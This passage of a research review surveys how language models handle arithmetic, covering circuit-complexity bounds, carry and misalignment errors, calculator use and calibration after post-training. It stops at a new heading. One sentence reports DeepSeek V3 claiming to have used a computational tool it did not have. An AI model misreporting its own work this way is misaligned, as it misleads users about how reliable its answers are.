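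This is stronger evidence than the probes because the researchers intervened on the running sum and the failure went away. The remedy has limited use, since someone has to know which intermediate value to teach, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is specific to multiplication.

The 1% figure that Bai and colleagues report also depends on their setup. Deng and colleagues used ten times as many training problems, and GPT-2 Small then got 29% of four-digit products right under standard training, though only 1% of five-digit ones. They also cite MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic, which reached 80% on four-digit products with 100 million parameters and 95% with 2 billion. More data and larger networks help at a fixed length. Bai and colleagues write that scaling does not help, but their evidence is one larger network trained on the same 80,800 problems. The comparison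 with implicit chain of thought shows that standard training can miss a solution that fits in two layers.

Including the steps in only part of the training data works less reliably. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained GPT-2-type networks on multiplication examples, a set share of which included the schoolbook steps, and then switched to rewarding correct answers. When every example included the steps, the networks soon learned to multiply by writing them out. When only one in ten did and the factors had seven digits, the networks failed to learn from the worked examples in all three attempts, and rewarding correct answers afterwards did not fix this.

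### What a network can represent and what training finds

A network may have some setting of its weights that multiplies correctly even if training doesn't find it. Implicit chain of thought has produced such a setting for four-digit factors in a two-layer network, so one exists at that size. For longer numbers, we need theory to tell whether one exists.

Complexity theorists study problems like this with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. These circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Chiang (2024) lists multiplying two numbers among the problems in TC⁰ in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*. He also proves that any yes-or-no question a transformer can answer in a single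 pass is in TC⁰, even if the transformer calculates with far higher precision than real models do.

The theorem shows that transformers can do no more than TC⁰ circuits, but they may do less. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, but this doesn't prove that any transformer can multiply. By contrast, deciding whether a nested formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs is true lies outside TC⁰ if a common assumption in the field holds. In that case, no transformer of fixed depth can do it in a single pass for formulas of every length.

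*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any length $n$, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can multiply numbers of that length correctly. Its width grows no faster than $n^2$, and the precision of its internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. The paper also proves that if the precision stays fixed, no width growing like a power of $n$ is enough. This may matter in practice because companies often run models at reduced precision to save money. In the paper's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, lower precision hurt multiplication more than the addition of two numbers.

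Feng and colleagues chose the weights in their construction by mathematical argument, so the proof doesn't show whether training would produce them. It also doesn't show that a single model can multiply numbers of every length, since longer numbers require a wider network.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, offer a reason why training has trouble. Take a function $f$ that turns a string of $N$ bits into a single bit. Its average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs:

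$$\mathrm{as}_N(f) = \frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{x}\bigl|\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}\bigr|$$

Here $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. The bits in the middle of a binary product are especially sensitive, like the thousands digit of 7,006,652, which changed no matter which input digit went up by 1. For addition, sensitivity grows far more slowly with length. Amiri and colleagues draw on a 2024 result by Hahn and Rofin that a transformer can represent a highly sensitive function only with weights so finely balanced that a small change ruins the solution. Training seldom finds such weights when the input is long. In Amiri and colleagues' own experiments with binary numbers, small transformers predicted the bits at the ends of the product exactly and did much worse on those in the middle.

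Writing out the working divides the calculation into steps that are each less sensitive. Amiri and colleagues prove that the working for a middle bit must grow at least in proportion to $N$, the length of the factors. The shortest version they found grows like $N \log N$, compared with $N^2$ for the schoolbook method. Small transformers that learned this shorter version succeeded at every length tested, up to 16 bits.

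The lower bound applies to the hardest inputs and assumes an idealised transformer in which each attention head attends to exactly one position. Real attention blends many positions, as does the construction by Feng and colleagues, so the two results don't conflict. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could manage with much shorter working and still be trainable.

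### An earlier and stronger claim

Two years before Bai and colleagues analyzed their network, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used multiplication to argue that transformers have a more basic weakness. The GPT-4 of that time got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right. To find out whether practice would help, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products, covering 80% of all pairs up to a certain size. It was nearly perfect on the held-back pairs, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The pattern was the same when they trained it with written steps, and when they spent $50,000 on a much longer run to see whether a general method would eventually emerge.

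Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched fragments of calculations from their training data. The partial calculations in problems a model got right appeared more often in that data than those in problems it got wrong. This is a correlation, and the researchers had no access to the models' activations. The later two-layer network is a counterexample to the general conclusion, because it was trained on only a thousandth of the possible problems and its activations show it assembling the right products for new ones.

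They also made a mathematical argument about long calculations. If a model makes an error at each step with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the other steps, it completes all $n$ steps correctly with probability

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a sixteen-step calculation succeeds 85% of the time and a hundred-step one 37%. This assumes a fixed error rate $\epsilon$. Better training can lower that rate, and a model that checks its written working can recover from some mistakes. Long calculations need very reliable steps, but the argument doesn't show that transformers can't achieve them. Dziri and colleagues noted that a transformer can express all the tasks they studied.

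Other parts of the paper have held up better. The researchers predicted from the statistics of multiplication that models would learn to get the first and last digits of the product from the first and last digits of the factors. This fits the order in which later studies saw models learn the digits. The failure on longer numbers also remains a serious finding. Bai and colleagues trained and tested their network only on four-digit factors, so its perfect score isn't evidence that it learned a method that works on five-digit factors.

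### A multiplier with 321 parameters

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026), a March reply, starts from longer numbers. Wei argues that researchers created the difficulty by writing the problem as a line of symbols and giving it to a transformer, and that they have wrongly attributed it to multiplication itself.

Wei lays out the product of two binary numbers as a grid, in which the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ starts with the value $a_i b_j$, either 0 or 1. At each step, the values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where they are added together. A cell in that column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to its neighbour. For 5 × 7, the grid settles on the binary form of 35 after six steps. Each cell's update depends only on the cell itself and its immediate neighbours.

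A neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly applies one rule to every cell, learned this procedure with 321 parameters. Wei trained it on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and it multiplied correctly at every length he tested, up to 4,096 bits, 683 times as long as the longest training numbers. Each test above 16 bits used 50 random pairs.

Much of Wei's disagreement with Bai and colleagues is about what "long-range dependency" means. Bai and colleagues mean that a middle digit of the product depends on input digits far away from it. This is a property of multiplication, so no layout can change it. Wei doesn't count a dependency as long-range if the information travels one cell at a time, however far it goes. His grid spreads the dependency over many short steps, and the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers. A transformer that writes only the answer has a fixed number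 of layers for each digit, so it is fairer to compare the grid with a model that writes out its working.

The automaton also gets help that the transformers trained only on questions and answers did not have. Its starting grid already contains every partial product in the right place, so it only has to add and carry. Wei trains the network on random intermediate grids, each paired with the correct next grid, so it never has to infer the intermediate states from final answers. This is even more guidance than the running sum that repaired the two-layer transformer.

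Wei's comparisons show that the layout alone is not enough. He gave the same grids and training to a transformer with 6,625 parameters, which learned the single steps perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them on grids larger than those in training. He attributes the failure to attention spreading differently as the grid grows. The result fits his theory, since he regards layout and architecture as inseparable, but it does not answer the original question about transformers. The experiments cover only binary numbers, and Wei acknowledges that decimal carries may need a more elaborate encoding, though he expects the rule to remain local.

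The two papers address different questions. Wei shows that binary multiplication has a simple local rule, which a tiny network can learn and extend to much longer numbers. This counts against any claim that multiplication is intrinsically hard for neural networks. Bai and colleagues explain why a transformer trained on questions and answers can fail to learn a solution that it has the capacity to represent. They attribute the failure to the standard training recipe, an explanation consistent with Wei's result. Their account is also closer to a language model's situation, since the model receives 1234 × 5678 as a line of text and has to work out which digits to combine.

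## How accurately current models calculate, and what kinds of mistakes they make

A model's accuracy in arithmetic differs greatly depending on whether the test requires a direct answer, allows written working or provides tools. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model has answered directly, because many current models write long working that the user never sees. Developers call this working reasoning or thinking, and an instruction to give only the answer doesn't necessarily turn it off.

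### Ten thousand sums

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, February 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tested plain addition. The researchers drew 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and sent each model the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 27B. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code.

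The researchers graded leniently. They removed commas, took the string of digits closest to the correct sum, and accepted the response if that string matched the sum exactly. If the sum was 1234, a model could pass by writing "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999," so the error rates are, if anything, too low.

Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. GPT-5 did comparatively well, with accuracy between 70% and 100%. Other prompts did not significantly improve the results.

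Bie and colleagues don't report whether hidden reasoning was on. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B have no such mode, so they answered without written working, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done some of the work in hidden reasoning. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

Findings about the kinds of mistakes are less outdated than the accuracy figures, because most mistakes follow two simple patterns. The first is the close carry error, where the model gets the carry wrong in a column whose digits sum to 9 or 10. The second is digit misalignment, where it adds the numbers with one shifted sideways.

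| Model | Digits per token | Share of errors that fit either pattern | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% | 1 digit |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% | 3 digits |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 digits |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% | 1 digit |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 digit |

The percentages are shares of each model's mistakes, so a high figure means the mistakes are easy to explain, regardless of how many there were. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mainly misaligned the numbers. Some of the remaining errors were "runaway" answers, at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

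### Carries that could go either way

Bie and colleagues identified close carry errors by comparing the model's answer with the correct one from left to right and stopping at the first wrong digit. They counted a close carry error if that digit was 1 too high and the column to its right summed to 9, or if it was 1 too low and that column summed to 10. These sums include any incoming carry. For 11 + 19 = 30, any answer in the twenties counts, because the units add up to 10 and the model has failed to carry the 1.

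For most of the models, off-by-one digits clustered heavily next to columns that sum to 9 or 10. Only about a fifth of columns have these sums, so most of the errors would appear next to other columns if models dropped and added carries at random.

A theory of addition errors by Wen and colleagues, which Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, describe and test, offers a reason. Suppose the network computes the carry into a column as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. If $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the two digits $j$ places to the right of column $p$, this "carry potential" is

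$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \geq 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^{j}}$$

In 4567 + 5433, the columns to the right of the thousands sum to 9, 9 and 10, so the potential is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1, and the carry into the thousands column is 1. In 4567 + 5432, the potential is 0.999 and the carry is 0. A little noise in the network could push either value across the boundary at 1, but a potential of 0.4 or 1.6 would need a lot of noise to produce the wrong carry. Wen and colleagues found that errors in ten-digit sums were concentrated near whole-number values of the potential.

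The two descriptions agree, because a column that sums to 9, counting its incoming carry, gives the next column a potential between 0.9 and 1, and a column that sums to 10 gives one between 1 and 1.1. Close carries are therefore those within 0.1 of the boundary. This is also what we would expect from a model that determines most carries by rough size, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do with two-digit sums, though nobody has traced the mechanism in the models Bie and colleagues tested.

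### Shifted by one token

Bie and colleagues detected misalignment by shifting one of the two numbers by up to ten places in either direction and adding again. They counted a misalignment error if the model's answer had the same first six digits as one of these shifted sums. For example, the correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. Shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, so an answer that begins with 567900 counts as a misalignment error. With 20 possible shifts and about a million possible six-digit openings, a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

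The size of the shift usually matches the number of digits in the model's tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 read long numbers in groups of three digits and most often shift by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models read one digit at a time and most often shift by one. The natural explanation is that the model uses the token next to the matching one in the second number. Except for GPT-5, the models nearly always align the numbers as if the first were longer, perhaps because people tend to write the longer number first.

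Tokenization also explains why longer sums are sometimes easier. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so a 99-digit number fills 33 tokens exactly, while a 100-digit number leaves one digit in a token of its own. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so its accuracy rises and falls every three digits while declining overall. Misalignment in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 follows the same three-digit pattern, which is absent in the models whose tokens are single digits.

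This is a correlation across a handful of models, although the earlier experiments that regrouped digits with commas make it more convincing. It also doesn't show that single-digit tokens would be better, since the models that use them made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help keep numbers aligned, and that leftover short tokens undo some of the benefit.

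### A small risk at every carry

A close carry error usually leaves most of the answer intact, which suggests that each one is a separate accident. Bie and colleagues propose a model with a single parameter. At each close carry, the language model errs with probability $p$, regardless of what happened at the others, and it makes no other mistakes. The chance of getting a sum with $n$ close carries right is then

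$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-p)^n$$

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to 9 and 9 sum to 10. This combined share of 19% stays the same when incoming carries are included, so a random 100-digit sum has about 19 close carries. If the chance of an error on each is $p = 0.01$, the predicted accuracy is $0.99^{19}$, or about 83%.

| Error rate per close carry | 20 digits | 50 digits | 100 digits |
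|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| 1% | 96% | 91% | 83% |
| 5% | 82% | 61% | 38% |

A model that handles 19 out of 20 borderline carries correctly would thus get most 100-digit sums wrong. Dziri and colleagues applied the same formula to long calculations, but here only the borderline columns count as risky steps.

A suitable choice of $p$ can match any set of accuracies at one length, so Bie and colleagues tested a more specific prediction. They took sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of these carries each model got right before its first carry error. If errors are independent, the first one should come after exactly $i$ successes with probability $p(1-p)^i$. The counts often matched this prediction closely, and Gemma 3 27B fitted best. Several other models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry,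 which is consistent with their generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits.

The formula covers only carries. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which mostly misalign the numbers, it leaves out the larger source of error.

### Products without written working

Addition is relatively easy for current models. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) compared eight leading models of 2025 on nine kinds of task, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models that reasoned little or not at all did about as well at addition as those that reasoned at length, but did very badly at multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations.

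The researchers scored these answers by how close they came. For a prediction $\hat{y}$ and a correct result $y$, the score is roughly the share of the 15 digits that are right before the first error:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{-\log_{10} e}{15}\right), \qquad e = \frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{|\hat{y}|+|y|}$$

An answer that is 1% off scores about 0.15. No model without reasoning scored above 0.6 on any of the hard operations. A score of 0.6 means about nine of 15 digits are correct, which is precise enough for many engineering uses but not for accounting.

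Bolton and colleagues tested models more recently, in October 2026, but only small open ones. They asked for 16,991 products, the largest of them three digits by four, and allowed at most ten output tokens, which left no room for working. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% right, Qwen3.5-2B 56.4%, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 50.4%, Gemma 4 E2B 28.8% and Llama 3.2 3B 25.0%. More than half of the problems had no factor longer than two digits, so these averages overstate how well the models multiply longer numbers. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of the three-digit by three-digit products right.

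The model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so it usually got the size right. However, the theory of noisy carries did not extend to multiplication. When Bolton and colleagues fitted it to the two-digit products, it predicted the errors less well than a constant error rate did. This may be because multiplication produces a much wider range of carries.

Wrong digits from Qwen3.5-2B tended to have the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. In the tens column, 92.7% of wrong digits had the right parity, against 44.4% expected by chance. The pattern disappeared in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, where 64% and 85% of the errors, respectively, were off by one.

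Researchers have found that several models have an internal feature that tracks whether a number is odd or even. This feature may survive when the model loses track of the exact digit, but Bolton and colleagues have not yet looked inside the networks. The parity effect was, however, far weaker in the other two Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama and Gemma. It also doesn't track accuracy, since the smaller Qwen3.5 model got more products right.

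### Arithmetic load

How large a product can a model manage? Counting digits is a crude guide, because 4000 × 3000 is much easier than 4267 × 3819. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, define an "arithmetic load" that allows for zeros:

$$C = (\text{total digits}) \times (\text{non-zero digits})$$

The load $C$ of a multiplication is the total number of digits in the factors times the number of non-zero digits. It is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36 and 4 × 2 = 8 for 40 × 30. Long multiplication never requires more than $C/4$ non-zero one-digit products, and it requires exactly $C/4$ when the factors have the same length and no zeros. The load ignores carries, but more complicated measures that count carries predict accuracy only slightly better.

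Balter and colleagues generated 10,000 products and presented each as text, as an image and, where possible, as audio. They also tried numbers spelled out as words. For each model and format they fitted a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 C)}}$$

Predicted accuracy falls to 50% at a load of $-\beta_0/\beta_1$. For products without zeros, the load is 49 for three digits by four, 64 for four by four, 81 for four by five, and 100 for five by five.

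| Model | Numerals as text | Image of numerals | Image of number words | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 75.1 | 74.3 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 61.9 | 50.8 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 66.9 | 60.6 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.3 | 49.8 | 49.6 | – |

The format of a problem hardly matters for most models. The main exception is Grok 4.20, which handled a much smaller load when the problem was presented as an image of spelled-out numbers. When Balter and colleagues tested whether the models could read or hear the numbers correctly, accuracy was above 99% in every format, so misreading explains little of the models' failure.

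Accuracy falls abruptly as load increases. For products typed as numerals, the fitted curve for GPT-5.4 gives 96% accuracy on three-by-four-digit products, 68% on four-by-four, 12% on four-by-five and less than 1% on five-by-five. A four-by-four product requires 16 one-digit products and a five-by-five product requires 25. If each of these steps carried the same independent risk of error, 68% accuracy on the smaller problem would imply about $0.68^{25/16}$, or 55%, on the larger one, far above the fitted figure. Something besides the number of steps must therefore make larger products harder. One candidate is the number of one-digit products that contribute to each middle digit, which also grows.

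Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the other models. It made no mistakes up to a load of 100 in any format, so Balter and colleagues extended the test to 400. It began to make mistakes at around 360, for example on 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also took more than an hour for each format, where other models took minutes, and used at least ten times as many output tokens. Balter and colleagues don't state the other models' thinking settings, but the difference in output suggests that those models wrote much less working. If so, the comparison is largely between different amounts of working rather than between models.

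### What written working adds

Kreitner and colleagues also found that models improved on multiplication and the other hard operations only when they could reason at length, which took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether closed models such as GPT-5 used them anyway, so they treat those models' scores as upper limits.

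More recent commercial models do well in *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), a developer's informal check updated on 15 June 2026. Each model attempts seven multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 attempts right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4 Mini each got 30. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10. In May 2025, no model had passed the nine-digit problem, and OpenAI's reasoning models led with six of the seven.

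The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Seven problems is a small sample, and five attempts at the same product are weaker evidence than five different products. The nine-digit problem multiplies 123,456,789 by 987,654,321, a well-known product that a model may have seen in training. The 2025 answer key also had this product wrong, because JavaScript cannot store a whole number of that size exactly and had rounded the correct result, 121,932,631,112,635,269. The key may therefore have marked an exact answer wrong, and sanand0 did not rerun the older models after correcting it.

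The check also doesn't separate the three conditions cleanly. Several of the 2025 models wrote out their working. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced 8,901,234 with 9,000,000 − 98,766 to simplify a product. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got five attempts wrong, although the hardest problem has a load of 324, which is below the level at which Balter and colleagues saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy begin to fall. Different amounts of working could explain the discrepancy.

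Working through a problem step by step introduces its own mistakes. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-8B multiplying 62 by 79. The model correctly wrote 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. The addition requires no carrying, and the model had already finished the harder part, the multiplication. After further training with reinforcement learning, it got the sum right.

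Models also commonly leave out steps. Balter and colleagues gave two Qwen models extra training on worked examples of one particular method, such as column multiplication or rounding and then correcting. Across three methods and 144 test problems, the smaller model's answers changed from right to wrong in 113 cases and from wrong to right in one. For the larger model, the figures were 117 and four. In the wrong answers, the researchers repeatedly found missing partial products but no dropped carries. Extra training on the layout of worked solutions, with no particular method, also did much more harm than good, so the harm may have come from imitating artificial examples rather than from the methods.

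Step-by-step working may add little on calculations that a model can already do without it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested three successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on sums of two, four and six digits. Each version answered every problem once directly and once after step-by-step working. Only the final version, which had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, was significantly more accurate with working, by 6.2 percentage points. Its advantage over the first version was not significant.

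Dalton then gave each version working that another version had written. All three were more accurate with the final version's working than with working from either of the others, so the later training had improved the working the model wrote more than its ability to use it. The comparison between direct answers and answers given with working includes only problems on which both attempts finished within 2,048 tokens. It therefore excludes cases where the final version failed to stop, which sometimes happened, especially on six-digit sums, and which a user would regard as failures.

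### Errors over many simple steps

Long calculations, unlike single sums, test whether a model can repeat an easy step without making a mistake. For *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task with almost no other difficulty. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives a whole number between −99 and 99 for each of a set of five-letter words. The model receives words, looks up their values and keeps a running total. The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the prompt.

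If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently, and the model never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with overall success rate $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. This improvement of less than one percentage point would barely show on a test of single sums, but it lets the model handle tasks ten times as long.

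In the first experiment, models received one word per turn and replied with the new total, without writing out any working. Nearly all got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through fifteen turns without an error. Larger models went more turns before making an error, although the smaller ones could also perform a single step almost perfectly.

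Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier replies to vary the share that were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more the models made at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at that turn when the history was error-free, but they too got worse when it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It may occur because the models are trained to continue text plausibly, and another error is a plausible continuation of a history full of errors.

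This doesn't contradict the finding that carry errors are roughly independent, because Bie and colleagues counted successes only up to the first mistake and didn't measure what happened after it. They also limited their misalignment test to six digits because models tend to make further errors once they have gone wrong.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason before each reply did not show self-conditioning, the tendency to make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason, while asking them to check their own answers only partly fixed the problem.

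A second experiment gave the model many words at once and asked only for the total. The answer is a very short number, so without written working the task is close to a test of what a model can compute in a single pass. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the other models tested this way could not reliably add more than about six values. With reasoning, and with 80% accuracy as the threshold, GPT-5 could add 2,176 values, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, Grok 4 could add 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These results are for 2025 models on an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues note that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in practice.

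### What a calculator fixes

A tool such as code execution removes both carry errors and misalignments. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python script, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not fall substantially as the numbers got longer. Its advantage was greatest above 50 digits.

The model still made two kinds of mistakes. Sometimes it answered without running any code, with the usual risk of error. At other times the program returned the right sum, but the model copied it incorrectly into its reply. A single copying error in a 100-digit result makes the answer wrong.

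A model may also claim to have used a tool it doesn't have. In the 2025 round of sanand0's check, DeepSeek V3 referred to a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist. Kreitner and colleagues point out that a program can help only if the model recognises that a calculation is needed and writes it correctly. If the model sends 1234 × 5687 instead of 1234 × 5678, the result will be wrong even though the program calculates correctly.

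Software can easily catch skipped tool calls and copying errors. It can check the log to see whether the model ran any code, and compare the digits in the reply with those the program returned.

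## The internal signal that an answer is right, and how it is distorted in words

Software can check a sum, but not most of the answers people want from a language model. Someone who asks about a drug or a court case often has only the model's own account of how reliable the answer is. That account is useful if the network contains information about whether the answer is right and the model's words reflect it. Research since 2022 suggests that networks often contain this information, but that the models' words often fail to reflect it.

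### Asking a model to grade its own answer

The early evidence comes from models that had only been pretrained. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models gave to the letters matched their accuracy well. The letters help because they make each option a single token, so its probability isn't split across different wordings.

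To answer a multiple-choice question, a model only has to compare the options with one another. When researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", models had to judge whether any of the other options was right. Their accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely.

They had more success with a true-or-false format. The model first answers a question in its own words. They then show it the question again with that answer labeled as a proposed answer, and ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). It comes directly from the token probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write a percentage.

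Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% for typical answers. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, word problems and programming. Performance improved again when the prompt also listed five answers that the model had generated to the same question. If the list for the third US president contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, for example, it is some evidence against Monroe. The list helped more with short answers than with long ones. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than the model's answers in general, and the difference grew with model size.

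### Predicting success before answering

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", applies to a question the model has not yet answered. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put the question into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added a small output unit that takes the network's state at the last token of the question as input, and trained both the unit and the rest of the network to predict the label.

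P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The harder test was whether a 52-billion-parameter model trained only on trivia could predict its success at other tasks. The table compares it with a version trained on the first four tasks.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
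| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic problems well but was poorly calibrated on them, so its Brier score there was much worse than after training on all four tasks. On story completion, P(IK) was low for nearly every question, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would have scored. Neither version was trained on the word problems. Training on all four tasks improved P(IK) on them, but also turned its underconfidence into overconfidence.

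P(IK) responded sensibly to new information in the prompt. For an obscure question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put an encyclopedia article containing the answer before the question. On word problems, correct hints raised P(IK) and hints from another problem lowered it. Hints that led to a wrong answer made it somewhat too high.

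### What post-training does to the probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick check on a model post-trained with human feedback, and its probabilities were badly calibrated. A single correction largely repaired them on three separate tests. A network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option and converts the scores to probabilities, and the conversion can include a "temperature" $T$:

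$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, these are the model's ordinary probabilities. The researchers used $T = 2.5$, which turns 99% and 1% into about 86% and 14%. The order of the options stays the same, so the correction works only if post-training has exaggerated the probabilities in a regular way. They warned that more intensive training might cause damage that adjusting the temperature cannot undo.

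OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) plotted calibration before and after post-training, and later papers often cite it as evidence that post-training worsens calibration. Calibration also differed between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. That comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training, because the models differ in many other ways.

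*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) narrows down the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions were both better calibrated than the third, which had also gone through preference training and was significantly miscalibrated. The proposed explanation is that the objective in preference training, unlike the one used in the two earlier stages, does not reward accurate probabilities. Pretraining and instruction tuning both penalise a model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty rewards accurate probabilities because it is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

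Newer models show the same loss. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With identical prompts, the post-trained versions were on average 3.7 percentage points more accurate, but their expected calibration error was 0.131 higher. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, raised the error by another 0.027. The total increase ranged from 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B.

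Developers usually combine instruction tuning with preference training, so we can't tell from these six comparisons which stage caused the damage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues, who found that the reward models used in preference training often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

### Declining by default

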